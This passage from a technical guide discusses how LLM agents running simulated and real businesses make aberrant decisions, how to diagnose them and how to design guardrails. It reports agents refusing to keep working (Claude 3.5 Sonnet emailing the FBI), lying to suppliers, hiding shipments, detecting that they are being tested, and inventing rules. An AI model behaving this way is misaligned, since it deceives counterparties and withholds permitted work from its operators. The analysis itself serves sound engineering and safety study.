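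In an early demonstration, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. The main agent began with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered stock by email and told a second agent to fill the machine. At each step, the main agent received the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, and it could also keep notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best performer, finished with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

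The failures usually began when an agent assumed that goods had already arrived on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email. The delivery came later in the day, so the agent got an error message when it asked for the machine to be filled. A person would have checked again that afternoon, but many of the agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong and acted on that conclusion for the rest of the run.

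In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft and wrote an email to the FBI. It then refused every request to carry on, although by its own count it had lost only $24 and still had $476, enough to resume the business. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not sending goods that had arrived. It shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second and raised its demand over a $272.50 order to $30,926.50. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini got stuck describing its actions instead of performing them.

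The false belief probably outlasted the misread email, which eventually drops out of a 30,000-token window, because the agent kept restating it in its own complaints, so there was always a recent copy in the context. A full memory doesn't seem to have been the main reason sales stopped. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day the memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. A correlation based on nine averages is weak evidence, but GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

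Backlund and Petersson report that agents rarely recovered from these loops. In one run that did recover, Gemini 2.0 Flash had announced by its 245th message that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email, which had been in its inbox for some time, was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again, and sales resumed.

### What newer models still do

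The best current models no longer seem to break down in this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to Vending-Bench, runs for a simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries, customers who demand refunds, and better tools for notes and reminders. The company drew on its experience with real vending machines, of which it had installed seven by its *Safety Report August 2025*.

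GPT-6 Astra leads the table with an average of $15,514.70 from the same starting $500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. Grok 4.3, also a recent model, did much worse and ended with an average of $35.

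Results also seem to vary less between runs, at least for the leader, GPT-6 Astra. The table lists plus or minus $1,074 beside its average. The coefficient of variation is 7% if that figure is a standard deviation, or about 15% if it is the standard error of five runs. For Claude Opus 5, the corresponding percentages are 19% and 42%, so its results may still vary a good deal.

Five runs are too few to show that breakdowns have disappeared. Even if none of the five breaks down, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the confidence level used in the previous section. A model can also behave steadily and still earn much less than a good strategy would. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, about four times the best model's result.

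In newer models, a bad idea can still persist in the agent's notes, though with less dramatic results. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes, as a policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. A note like this can outlast the context in which the agent wrote it and affect every later delivery. This policy isn't an aberrant decision in the sense used here, but a note with a wrong price would persist in the same way. Andon Labs remark that models misremember prices "all the time", so this is a realistic worry.

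A false figure can also become a real price when another party acts on it. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and asked to pay $1.00, but the supplier refused. The agent then told a competing supplier that $1.00 was its current price, and the competitor matched it. This lie helped the agent, but an honest mistake about a price could spread the same way and cost it money.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 was suspicious all year. It recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. Its suspicion was largely correct and may not explain the result, because the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 also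 did poorly, with $5,422. Still, an agent that treats every new event as part of a trap somewhat resembles one that treats every new fee as theft.

Shops with real customers provide less evidence about how errors spread, because a business can lose money without making any aberrant decision. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported favourably on an AI-run café in Stockholm after two weeks. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local report of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. Stocking things that nobody wants is enough to explain both the lack of customers and the losses.

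*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the most recent test, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses of $18 to $503 per business and 12 sales in total. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing. No business lost much more than half its capital, but 77 hours leaves little time for an early mistake to build up.

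## Finding the cause before adding a rule

A maximum price would stop the school in SimCity from charging 1,100,000, whatever made the agent output that figure. But if the agent is misreading a unit, it will propose the same price every month. The rule will reject it each time, and the school will sell at the system's fallback price. It is therefore worth finding the cause before adding a rule, or at least soon afterwards.

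### Rerunning the decision

The procedure starts with the log. For every call, the system should save the exact prompt, the model's raw output, the model version, the sampling settings, the time and the provider. If the system saves only the state, the developer has to rebuild the prompt later. The code may then insert a figure that someone has since corrected, and the error will seem to have vanished.

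The developer then sends the saved prompt to the model several hundred times, without carrying out any of the actions, and counts the absurd outputs. The count excludes the original error because that error is why the developer chose this prompt.

Suppose one decision in 100,000 is aberrant on average. The risk may be the same for every decision, or it may be 1% in one state out of a thousand and zero in the rest. If it is the same everywhere, 300 reruns of this prompt will almost certainly produce no aberrant decisions. If the prompt comes from one of the risky states, they will produce about three on average, with a 95% chance of at least one.

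If the error comes back, the next step is to change one thing in the prompt and do the same number of reruns. Suppose 120 of 300 reruns give an absurd price, but only 2 do once the prompt states the school's loan in the same unit as its price. The mismatched units are then the likely cause. A drop from 3 errors to none would be much weaker evidence, because by the rule of three, 300 clean reruns barely rule out an unchanged error rate of 1%.

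| Cause | What reruns of the saved prompt show | A change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling chance | The error almost never returns | None makes a clear difference |
| Wrong unit or misplaced decimal | The error returns, off by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 | Give every quantity in the unit of the answer |
| Stale or corrupted input | The error returns, and makes sense given the false figure | Correct the figure from an independent record |
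| Misleading prompt | The error returns, also in other states with the same wording | Move, reword or delete one sentence |
| Fault in the serving software | The error depends on the time, server or provider | Send the prompt to another provider |
| No stable policy | Answers scatter widely, or most share the same bad judgement | No small change helps |

Reruns are rarely exact repeats, even when the *temperature*, which controls randomness, is set to 0 so that the model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, and sometimes a different most probable token. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, by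 msuiche, reports that the lab's researchers got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests to one Qwen model.

Developers don't need an exact replay for most diagnoses, because they are comparing rates. Some serving software now offers exact replay for the cases that require it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang software whose results do not depend on how many requests the server handles at once.

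### Chance or a weak policy

Answers may vary because a sensible model occasionally samples a bad token, or because the model has no stable way of doing the task. Long and colleagues tested this in their Beer Game by taking the majority vote among 10 or 100 samples. If chance had caused the differences between identical runs, voting should have made the runs more alike, but it did not, and extreme orders remained. Taking the median order gave similar results.

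Voting cannot remove an error that most samples share, because it favors the most common answer. If a model over-orders in 60% of samples, a majority vote over three samples over-orders 65% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples does so about 98% of the time. If the model over-orders in 40% of samples, a vote over 101 does so about 2% of the time. Long and colleagues attribute their result to shared errors of this kind, such as ordering more beer for a shortage that beer already on its way will cover.

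A shared error explains why the orders stayed bad, but it doesn't fully explain why the runs still differed. The median of 100 independent samples from a bell curve varies about eight times less than a single sample, so something must have restored the differences. The most likely cause is the overreaction, because it makes small differences between runs grow from week to week, until the votes in two runs are about different situations.

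The researchers also had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games with random demand, and trained it to favour decisions that led to lower costs than comparable decisions in other games. In the standard game, its mean cost fell from 1,585 to 952, its coefficient of variation from 26% to 13%, and its worst result from 2,847 to 1,353. They conclude that the instability came largely from a lack of training for the task. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because such training often also makes a model's samples more alike. The improvement also depended on pooling experience from all four firms. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

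A developer can run a version of the voting test that takes less compute by drawing 100 samples from one saved prompt, splitting them into groups of ten, and taking the most common answer in each group. If the ten resulting answers are sensible and close together, the original error was probably due to chance. If they are all the same absurd value, most samples share the error, and its source may be the prompt, an input or the model. If they are far apart, the model probably has no stable policy for this state.

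### Wrong units and misplaced decimals

Ordinary arithmetic slips are usually too small to count as aberrant. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplications to do without a calculator. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, but its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, which is about 12 on a price of 1,100.

Unit errors are far larger. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave models the same word problems with the quantities written in different ways. One problem was to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, then answered 3,630 metres. It solved 98.0% of the problems in their original units but only 69.9% when the quantities were in smaller units, and 265 of the 301 wrong answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. An agent that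 confuses cents with dollars would make the same kind of mistake.

The other models in the study got at least 97% of the converted problems right, so this weakness isn't universal. Mistral Small 4's own accuracy ranged from 98.0% on one type of problem to 44.3% on another, so a developer who tests a pricing agent on only a few easy cases could miss the fault.

Heuristics may be part of the reason. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that the way models compare lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m fits rough cues from the numbers and units better than exact conversion. Models may also be slow to notice a wrong unit in their reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that inserting unit errors into models' reasoning lowered accuracy by about 9% on average. Models often rechecked their work after an arithmetic error, but they often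 carried unit errors through without flagging them. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, were mostly unaffected.

Checking that a number comes from a real source does not catch this. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, had ten small models extract figures from company filings and quote the line that contained each one. Code checked that each quotation was genuine and included the figure, but 944 wrong answers still passed. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, an easy mistake when a table's heading says that its figures are in millions. Retrying failed answers never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. It raised the number for seven of the ten models, although only four of these increases were statistically significant. In some cases, the model kept its wrong figure and found a line that contained it. Reasoning at length before answering reduced such errors in all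 five ranked models that could do so.

Sometimes what looks like a model error is a parser error. Atta-Duncan's original parser could not read numbers such as 1.494 x 10^4, so Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5% on the problems that used this notation. After a small fix to the parser, it scored 99.6%. The original parser rejected what it couldn't read, but a more lenient one might have stopped at 1.494 and made the number 10,000 times too small. The raw output in the log immediately shows whether the model or the parser made the mistake.

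### Stale or corrupted inputs

A decision can look like a unit error when the agent was missing information. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash describes an agent that meant to send a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency token. It bought the tokens, checked its balance and sent everything in the wallet, which was worth roughly $450,000. The wallet already held 5% of the token's total supply, a gift from days earlier that the agent had lost track of when its session was reset.

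The transfer was about 1,500 times too large, but the error was not a misplaced decimal point. The saved prompt had the correct balance and lacked only the history, so rerunning it might well produce the same transfer. The obvious test would be to add one line about the gift and rerun it.

Lost history can also produce less dramatic errors. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug in its coding agent. To save users money, the software was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it did so again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

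The bug got through code reviews and automated tests, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce inside the company. A log of the exact text that reached the model would have shown that the reasoning was missing.

### Misleading prompts in DX Terminal Pro

In the DX Terminal Pro market, 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of tracing such agents' failures to particular sentences in a prompt.

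Each user put ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into a vault that a single agent managed. Users could write strategies in plain language and set five sliders, such as trade size and risk, but they could not choose ordinary trades themselves. The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends largely on attention, and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade.

About every five minutes, code assembled a prompt from market data, the agent's holdings, the user's settings and the agent's recent decisions. The model then had to output exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Code outside the model enforced hard limits. An agent that was active throughout made more than 6,000 decisions. Together, the agents made 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 blockchain actions and about $20 million of trades. They all ran the same Qwen model, and the team did not change the model, prompt template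 or servers during the event.

Before launch, the team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It saved 3,000 situations, each with its market data, holdings, strategy and settings, and replayed them with each candidate prompt. It also ran about 2,000 agents at a time over many steps, which can reveal failures that build up as an agent reads its own past decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning by what had driven each decision.

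The clearest result came from moving the sentence that told agents every trade costs 2.3% in fees. When the team moved it from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first and changed nothing else, the share of reasoning samples that cited it rose from 3% to 74%. With the fee in the first paragraph, agents often saw a price move and declined to act on it. The fee was the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to observe. That share fell below 10% after the team placed the fee next to the tokens' typical daily moves of 10–50%.

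Agents also cited invented rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in their reasoning for 57% of sell decisions. The team removed wording that sounded like law, told agents that their earlier decisions were context and not precedent, and banned invented rules and thresholds. The share then fell to 3%. Because the fix combined several changes, it is unclear which mattered most.

The most costly misreading involved a payout. The game periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders. During the elimination of one token, DOGPANTS, its price crashed, and the prompt emphasized the crash more than the compensation. Agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid better. The team rewrote that section of the prompt to explain the payout first, without telling agents what to do. The share of capital that agents had invested later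 rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

A limit on the size of a single sale would probably have allowed most of these orders, because each was a reasonable response to a crash. No guardrail would have helped the agents that avoided trading because they gave too much weight to fees. In similar faults, some agents traded because a certain number of steps had passed, and some treated rough figures in the prompt as targets.

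These figures come from tests before launch, and most depend on another model's reading of the agents' reasoning, but that reasoning does not always show the cause of a decision. Barton and colleagues describe a separate test, MEMEbench, that replayed trading situations with the tokens' names swapped. Over 18,560 calls, models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. Swapping the names revealed an influence that reading the explanations would have missed.

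Reruns miss behaviour that only looks strange across many agents. On the third day of the live event, 1,544 of 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. Any one of those purchases would look normal in a rerun. The agents could not communicate, but each purchase raised the trading volume that the next agents saw.

### Faults in the serving software

A capable model with a correct prompt can still produce nonsense if the software that runs the model is faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three such faults that overlapped in August and early September.

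On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in code. Engineers reversed the change on September 2. Anthropic does not mention wrong prices, but a misplaced digit would be harder to spot than a Thai word because it would still produce a valid number.

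A second fault, in a compiler, sometimes excluded the most probable token. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and its behavior changed with unrelated details such as whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An exact replay in a mode that removes the effect of batch size might never reproduce such a fault.

The remaining fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so one agent could produce a burst of errors while others running the same prompt produced none.

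Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A developer who sees only the outputs can easily confuse a serving fault with chance, since either kind of error may be gone when the developer reruns the prompt a week later. Time stamps help to separate them, because chance errors should be spread across the log, whereas a serving fault tends to produce errors in unrelated prompts during the same hours or days. Token probabilities also help, if the provider reports them. A chance error should have had a low probability, while the misconfigured servers gave bad tokens a high one. Sending the same prompts to another provider is also useful while the fault lasts, because the misconfiguration did not affect Claude on outside cloud platforms.

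### When to fix the source

The case for a guardrail is clearest when errors come from chance in sampling, because there is no specific fault to fix. Lowering the temperature may make these errors rarer, but a check can stop the ones that remain. At one error in 100,000 decisions, the check will rarely trigger.

Misleading prompts and bad inputs need to be fixed. A guardrail may block the largest consequences, as a spending limit would have blocked the $450,000 transfer, but the agent will still misjudge everything within the limit. Unit errors need both a fix and a guardrail. Ordinary code can do the conversions and show every amount in a single unit, while a limit on price changes catches most of the remaining errors by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

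A developer usually cannot repair a provider's servers, so the practical response is to switch providers or return to an earlier version. A guardrail can limit the damage until someone notices the fault.

If the model has no stable policy, the lasting remedies are a better model, training for the task, or a formula that makes the decision instead. A guardrail can still limit the losses, and may be the only option when the developer cannot retrain the model. But if the agent proposes an absurd price in 40% of reruns, the guardrail sets the price in two months out of five, so its fallback needs as much thought as any other pricing policy.

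## Choosing the checks and where to enforce them

No single rule stops every bad price, so a pricing system needs several, and an action should take effect only if it passes them all. The order matters because some rules only work on actions that have already passed others. For example, code cannot compare a price with a maximum until it has the price as a number, and the ratio of a new price to an old one is meaningless if the new price is negative.

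The table lists the usual checks in the order in which an action meets them. The numbers in the rules are placeholders.

| Check | Rule | An error it stops | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and types | `price is a finite number` | Text in place of a number | A price of 1,100,000 |
| Permitted actions | `action in allowed and good in goods_sold` | A price for a good the firm doesn't sell | An absurd price for a good it does sell |
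| Absolute bounds | `1 <= price <= 10000` | A negative price | A jump from 50 to 5,200 |
| Rate-of-change limit | `abs(ln(price / old_price)) <= ln(2)` | A price in cents instead of dollars | A rise of 5% every month |
| Consistency with other facts | `price >= unit_cost` and `quantity * supplier_price <= cash` | An order the firm cannot pay for | A price based on a false cost figure |
| Cumulative limit | `spent_today + order_cost <= daily_budget` | The tenth order for the same goods in one day | One foolish order within the budget |
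| Halt for the whole system | `if rejections_last_hour > 20: stop_all()` | A server fault that affects many agents | An error that passes every other check |

The format check should be strict. A lenient parser could correctly read "52 dollars" as 52, but it would also read "5200 cents" as 5,200 dollars. A parser that ignores extra values would misread `adjust_price('Education', 5,200)` and set the price to 5, because the comma splits 5,200 into two values.

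A rule is also safer if it states which actions to accept rather than which to reject. Feng and colleagues ask SimCity's agents for replies that the Python function `json.loads` can read. That function accepts the value NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A rule that rejects prices above 10,000 therefore lets NaN through, while a rule that accepts only prices between 1 and 10,000 blocks it.

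Absolute bounds have to be wide if prices vary as much as they do in SimCity, so they mostly serve as a backstop. But they can change over time. In DX Terminal Pro, the cryptocurrency market from the previous section, an agent could at first spend at most 0.01 ether per purchase on a newly launched token. The cap rose by 0.01 ether every five minutes and was lifted after 50 minutes.

Consistency checks use facts that the system already has. SimCity's school spent 2,378.54 in the sample month and, at its listed price, sold about 8.4 units, so each unit cost it about 284. A check that blocks prices below cost would stop a price of 200 but miss a price of 700, which is plausible but wrong. It would also raise false alarms, since a shop is right to sell fish at a loss when the fish is about to spoil.

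A check's effect also depends on which fact it uses. The same prompt lists the school's "loanable amount" as 1,984,571, more than 80 times its cash, although the school is already late on a loan. Checking loan requests against the loanable amount would allow almost any of them, while checking against cash or monthly profit would stop the large ones.

Cumulative limits are necessary because a cap on each action does not cap the total. In DX Terminal Pro, the strictest cap a user could set on one trade was 5% of the available ether. An agent that bought at every opportunity could still spend 51% of its ether in 14 purchases, which would take about an hour. Barton and colleagues' checks also include position limits, which normally restrict how much of one asset an account may hold. If several agents share a budget, the code must add each order to the running total before sending it, or two agents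 could spend the same money at the same time.

A halt is useful when many agents go wrong at the same time, but ordinary trading can look much the same. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions on which at least 10 agents sold the same token within 10 minutes. A halt triggered by that pattern would have stopped the market about 185 times a day.

### Measuring a price change

A percentage limit that is the same in both directions is stricter on rises than on cuts. A tenfold rise is a change of +900%, but a tenfold cut is a change of −90%. A 90% limit would therefore allow the tenfold cut but block a doubling.

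The natural logarithm of the new price divided by the old one does not have this problem. If the old price is 50, then ln(500/50) is 2.303 and ln(5/50) is −2.303, so the two changes have the same size. The rule in the table sets a limit of ln(2), about 0.693, so the new price can be anywhere from half to double the old one. For small changes, the logarithm is close to the percentage. A rise from 50 to 52 is 4%, and its logarithm is 0.039.

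Logarithms of price changes also add up correctly over time. A rise of 25% followed by a cut of 20% returns a price to where it started, and the logarithms of the two changes add up to 0, whereas the percentages add up to 5. Code can therefore limit a year's total movement by adding the logarithms of the monthly changes. A limit of one doubling a year would still permit a rise of 5% every month, or 80% over twelve months.

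The main weakness of this limit is that it assumes there is an old price and that it was reasonable. A new product has no old price. If a price of 50,000 has got through, the limit slows the correction, because a firm that can at most halve its price each month needs ten months to get back to about 50.

### Distance from the median

A developer can compare a proposed price with a group of prices, such as the firm's last ten, rather than with one old price. A common method is to reject anything more than three standard deviations from the group's mean, but a single huge value in the group inflates both the mean and the standard deviation.

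Suppose the last ten prices were 48, 49, 49, 50, 50, 51, 51, 52, 53 and an erroneous 5,200. The mean is 565 and the standard deviation about 1,628. A new proposal of 2,000 is only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, so it passes a limit of three standard deviations. The 5,200 itself also passes, because it inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. No value in a group of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.85 for ten values.

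The *median*, the middle value when the prices are in order, is 50.5 here. It would still be 50.5 if the error were 5,200,000, because only the order counts. A matching measure of spread is the *median absolute deviation*, or MAD. To find it, take the distance of each price from the median, and then take the median of those distances. In this example it is 1.5. The distance of a proposal x from the median is then

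M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 puts M on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. For data that follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.4826 times the MAD (Real Statistics, *Identifying Outliers using MAD*), and 0.6745 is 1/1.4826. Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, suggest treating a value as an outlier if M is above 3.5 or below −3.5. With these ten prices, the rule accepts anything from about 42.7 to 58.3 and rejects the proposal of 2,000, for which M is 877.

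This method fails if more than half the prices are identical, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. This can happen with agents that rarely change their prices, and the simplest remedy is to set a minimum for the MAD. The median also becomes unreliable once most of the values are wrong, for example if an absurd price was in place for six of the last ten months.

The prices in the group must also be comparable. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* gives the example of a 75°F temperature, which may look normal against a whole year but is a clear anomaly in January. Likewise, a check that compares a hotel's price with prices from the whole year might miss a summer price charged in the off-season.

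### One firm's proposals

Suppose a firm charges 50 for its product. An ingredient has become more expensive, so each unit now costs the firm 51. Using the rules in the first table, five possible proposals would fare as follows:

| Proposal | Format | Bounds, 1 to 10,000 | ln(new/old), at most 0.693 either way | At least the cost of 51 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "52 dollars" | Fails | – | – | – | Rejected |
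| −3 | Passes | Fails | – | – | Rejected |
| 5,200 | Passes | Passes | 4.64, fails | – | Rejected |
| 49 | Passes | Passes | −0.02, passes | Fails | Rejected |
| 52 | Passes | Passes | 0.04, passes | Passes | Accepted |

The table omits the check on permitted actions because the firm sells this product and is allowed to change its price. A cumulative limit would accept 52 after comparing it with an older price, say 45 a year ago.

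The order matters because a limit on rises alone, such as `price / old_price <= 2`, would accept the price of −3, which gives a ratio of −0.06.

Rejecting the 49 is the least certain decision. Selling at a small loss for a month may be sensible if the ingredient will soon be cheap again, and the firm's current price of 50 is already below cost. Rejecting "52 dollars" is in one sense a false alarm, since the intended price was fine, but asking the agent again takes little effort. If one firm made all five proposals in a row, four rejections would be a good reason to stop it and look for the cause.

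### Narrowing the choices in advance

A developer can offer an agent only acceptable prices instead of rejecting bad ones. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had agents compete to sell identical goods, with all sales going to the cheapest seller. In several versions, an agent had to use a grid of 21 equally spaced prices, from its cost of 0.10 to 0.36, the most customers would pay. When an agent named a single price, code moved it to the nearest one on the grid. If the code found no valid price in the reply, or the price was out of range, the agent kept its previous price.

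Every price on this grid is between cost and 3.6 times cost, so the grid replaces both the absolute bounds and the cost check. But the researchers could build it only because they had set the cost and the customers' maximum price themselves. In a market like SimCity's, where normal prices differ by a factor of more than a thousand, a menu of multiples of the old price, such as 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.25, would be better.

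A price grid can also keep prices above cost. Suppose two firms both charge k steps above cost and split the customers equally. If one step of profit on every sale in the market counts as 1, each firm earns k/2. A firm that undercuts by one step gets all the customers and earns k − 1. At k = 2 both amounts are 1, so neither firm gains by undercutting, and both can settle at 0.126, which is 26% above cost. If they could choose any price, a slightly lower one would win the whole market, and competition would push prices down to cost.

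An agent that can choose any price can take advantage of rivals restricted to the grid. In a run with three firms, the unrestricted agent charged slightly less than the lowest prices of the two agents on the grid and earned 89% of the profit. In another run, where the agents could not see one another's prices, the unrestricted agent earned all the profit. These are single runs, and the agents also differed in other ways, so the grid may be only part of the explanation.

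A grid of allowed values also does not improve the choices agents make within it. In a market where the goods were not identical, agents free to choose any price ended up near the monopoly price, and restricting them to 21 prices did not change that. Hiding the rival's price from the prompt, or replacing the round-by-round history with a summary, did lower prices, roughly halving the gap between the agents' prices and competitive ones.

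An earlier simulation restricted its agents much further. Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*, had 100 households run by GPT-3.5 make two choices a month: how willing they were to work, and what share of their savings and income to spend. The prompt asked for each answer as a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, which leaves 51 options per choice. A formula set the price of the only good:

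new price = old price × (1 + φ)

Here φ is a random number between 0 and 0.10 × (demand − stock) / (the larger of demand and stock). The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the price cannot move by more than 10% in a month. If a household tried to spend a thousand times its wealth, it might buy up the entire stock, but the price would still rise by no more than 10% that month.

The drawback of this safety is that EconAgent has no firms, so it can't be used to study how agents set prices. Li and colleagues left pricing and hiring for later work. Feng and colleagues added firms in SimCity, which introduced the risk of a thousandfold price.

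Limiting the agent's choices works well when the sensible range is known in advance, as with a share of income. Checking decisions afterwards suits prices better because the agent can still respond to unusual conditions, but someone has to think of each rule and decide what happens after a rejection. Checking afterwards also makes errors easier to spot in the log. A rejected price of 5,200 is an obvious sign of trouble, but a confused agent limited to a menu may pick the highest price, which can look like a deliberate, ambitious choice.

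### In the prompt, the tool or the execution layer

A developer can state a rule in the prompt, build it into the tools the agent calls, or enforce it in the *execution layer*, the code that carries out the actions the agent requests. DX Terminal Pro used all three.

The prompt contained rules that called for judgement, such as selling only for a specific reason, and some that code could have enforced, such as waiting about 40 minutes before buying back a token. It also turned the user's setting for trade size into guidance. Agents typically spent about 2% of their available ether on a trade at the lowest setting and about 95% at the highest. A prompt can therefore shape behaviour effectively, but the model can still ignore it. The model can also mistake a maximum for a target. Agents told to "allocate up to 33%" kept trading to stay at 33%.

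The agent had tools only for buying, selling and observing. This kind of limit is simple and strong because the agent cannot request an action for which no tool exists. But the limit only covers what the agent does through those tools, so an agent that can also run its own code may find another way to perform a blocked action.

Checks in the execution layer apply regardless of the prompt or the model's output. Before submitting a trade, DX Terminal Pro checked that the token was on the permitted list and that the vault could pay. It also enforced two limits that users could set, a maximum trade size from 5% to 100% and a maximum *slippage* from 0.10% to 50%. Slippage is how much worse a trade turns out than expected, often because the trade itself moves the price or because others trade first.

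Base, the blockchain network on which DX Terminal Pro ran, gives the usual slippage rule in its documentation for a different application:

minimum received = expected amount × (10,000 − s) / 10,000

Here s is the permitted slippage in *basis points*, or hundredths of a per cent. If an agent expects 1,000 tokens and s is 50, the trade goes through only if the agent receives at least 995. The rule stops a large order from going through at terrible prices in a thin market. It doesn't stop an agent from buying a worthless token at the expected price, and at the loosest setting of 50% it allows a trade that returns only half the expected amount.

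The strongest restriction limited what the agent's account could do. A *smart contract*, a program that runs on the blockchain, controlled each user's vault. The agent's account, called the *operator*, could use the contract to swap one token for another, but it could not withdraw money, change the user's settings or strategies, transfer ownership of the vault, or call other contracts. Such an account could not have made the $450,000 transfer to a stranger described earlier, even with no rule limiting the size of transfers.

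But an account that can only swap can still lose money. With the 2.3% fee, an agent that repeatedly swapped everything it held would lose half of it after 30 trades, or two and a half hours at one trade every five minutes. The waiting periods in the prompt discouraged this, but a cumulative trading limit enforced in the execution layer would have been a firmer safeguard.

Stating a limit in the prompt makes sense even when code enforces it, because it keeps the agent from wasting steps on actions that will fail. DX Terminal Pro's prompt listed the maximum trade size and described it as a hard cap. A high-priority instruction from the user could override the guidance on how often to trade, but not this cap.

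### What the 99.9% figure leaves out

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of transactions *settled*, meaning that the blockchain carried them out. The figure covers only transactions that had passed the checks and been submitted, not malformed replies or actions that broke a rule, which the researchers counted separately.

A settlement rate of 99.9% is good evidence that the checks' definition of a valid trade matched the blockchain's, but it doesn't show how often the model made errors or how many of them the checks stopped. If agents propose 2,000 trades, the checks reject 1,000, and the blockchain settles 999 of the rest, the rate is 99.9%. It is also 99.9% if the checks reject nothing and 1,998 trades settle.

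Settlement also has little to do with whether a trade was wise. In the largest wave of selling, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, typically 9.5 seconds apart. Every sale that settled counted as a success, whatever the price.

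## Setting the limits and handling a rejected action

A developer has to choose a number for each limit and decide what the system does when an action exceeds it. These choices affect each other. For example, a tight price limit does little harm if a person reviews every blocked price within minutes, but much more if the firm has to keep a price that no longer covers its costs.

### Working from past price changes

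A developer can base a limit on price changes on a trusted record of past changes, either from earlier runs or from real shops. For each change, the developer takes the natural logarithm of the new price divided by the old one, then calculates the standard deviation of these values. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.08 for monthly changes, and the average change is zero. A limit of three standard deviations, or 0.24, allows a rise of up to 27% and a cut of up to 21%.

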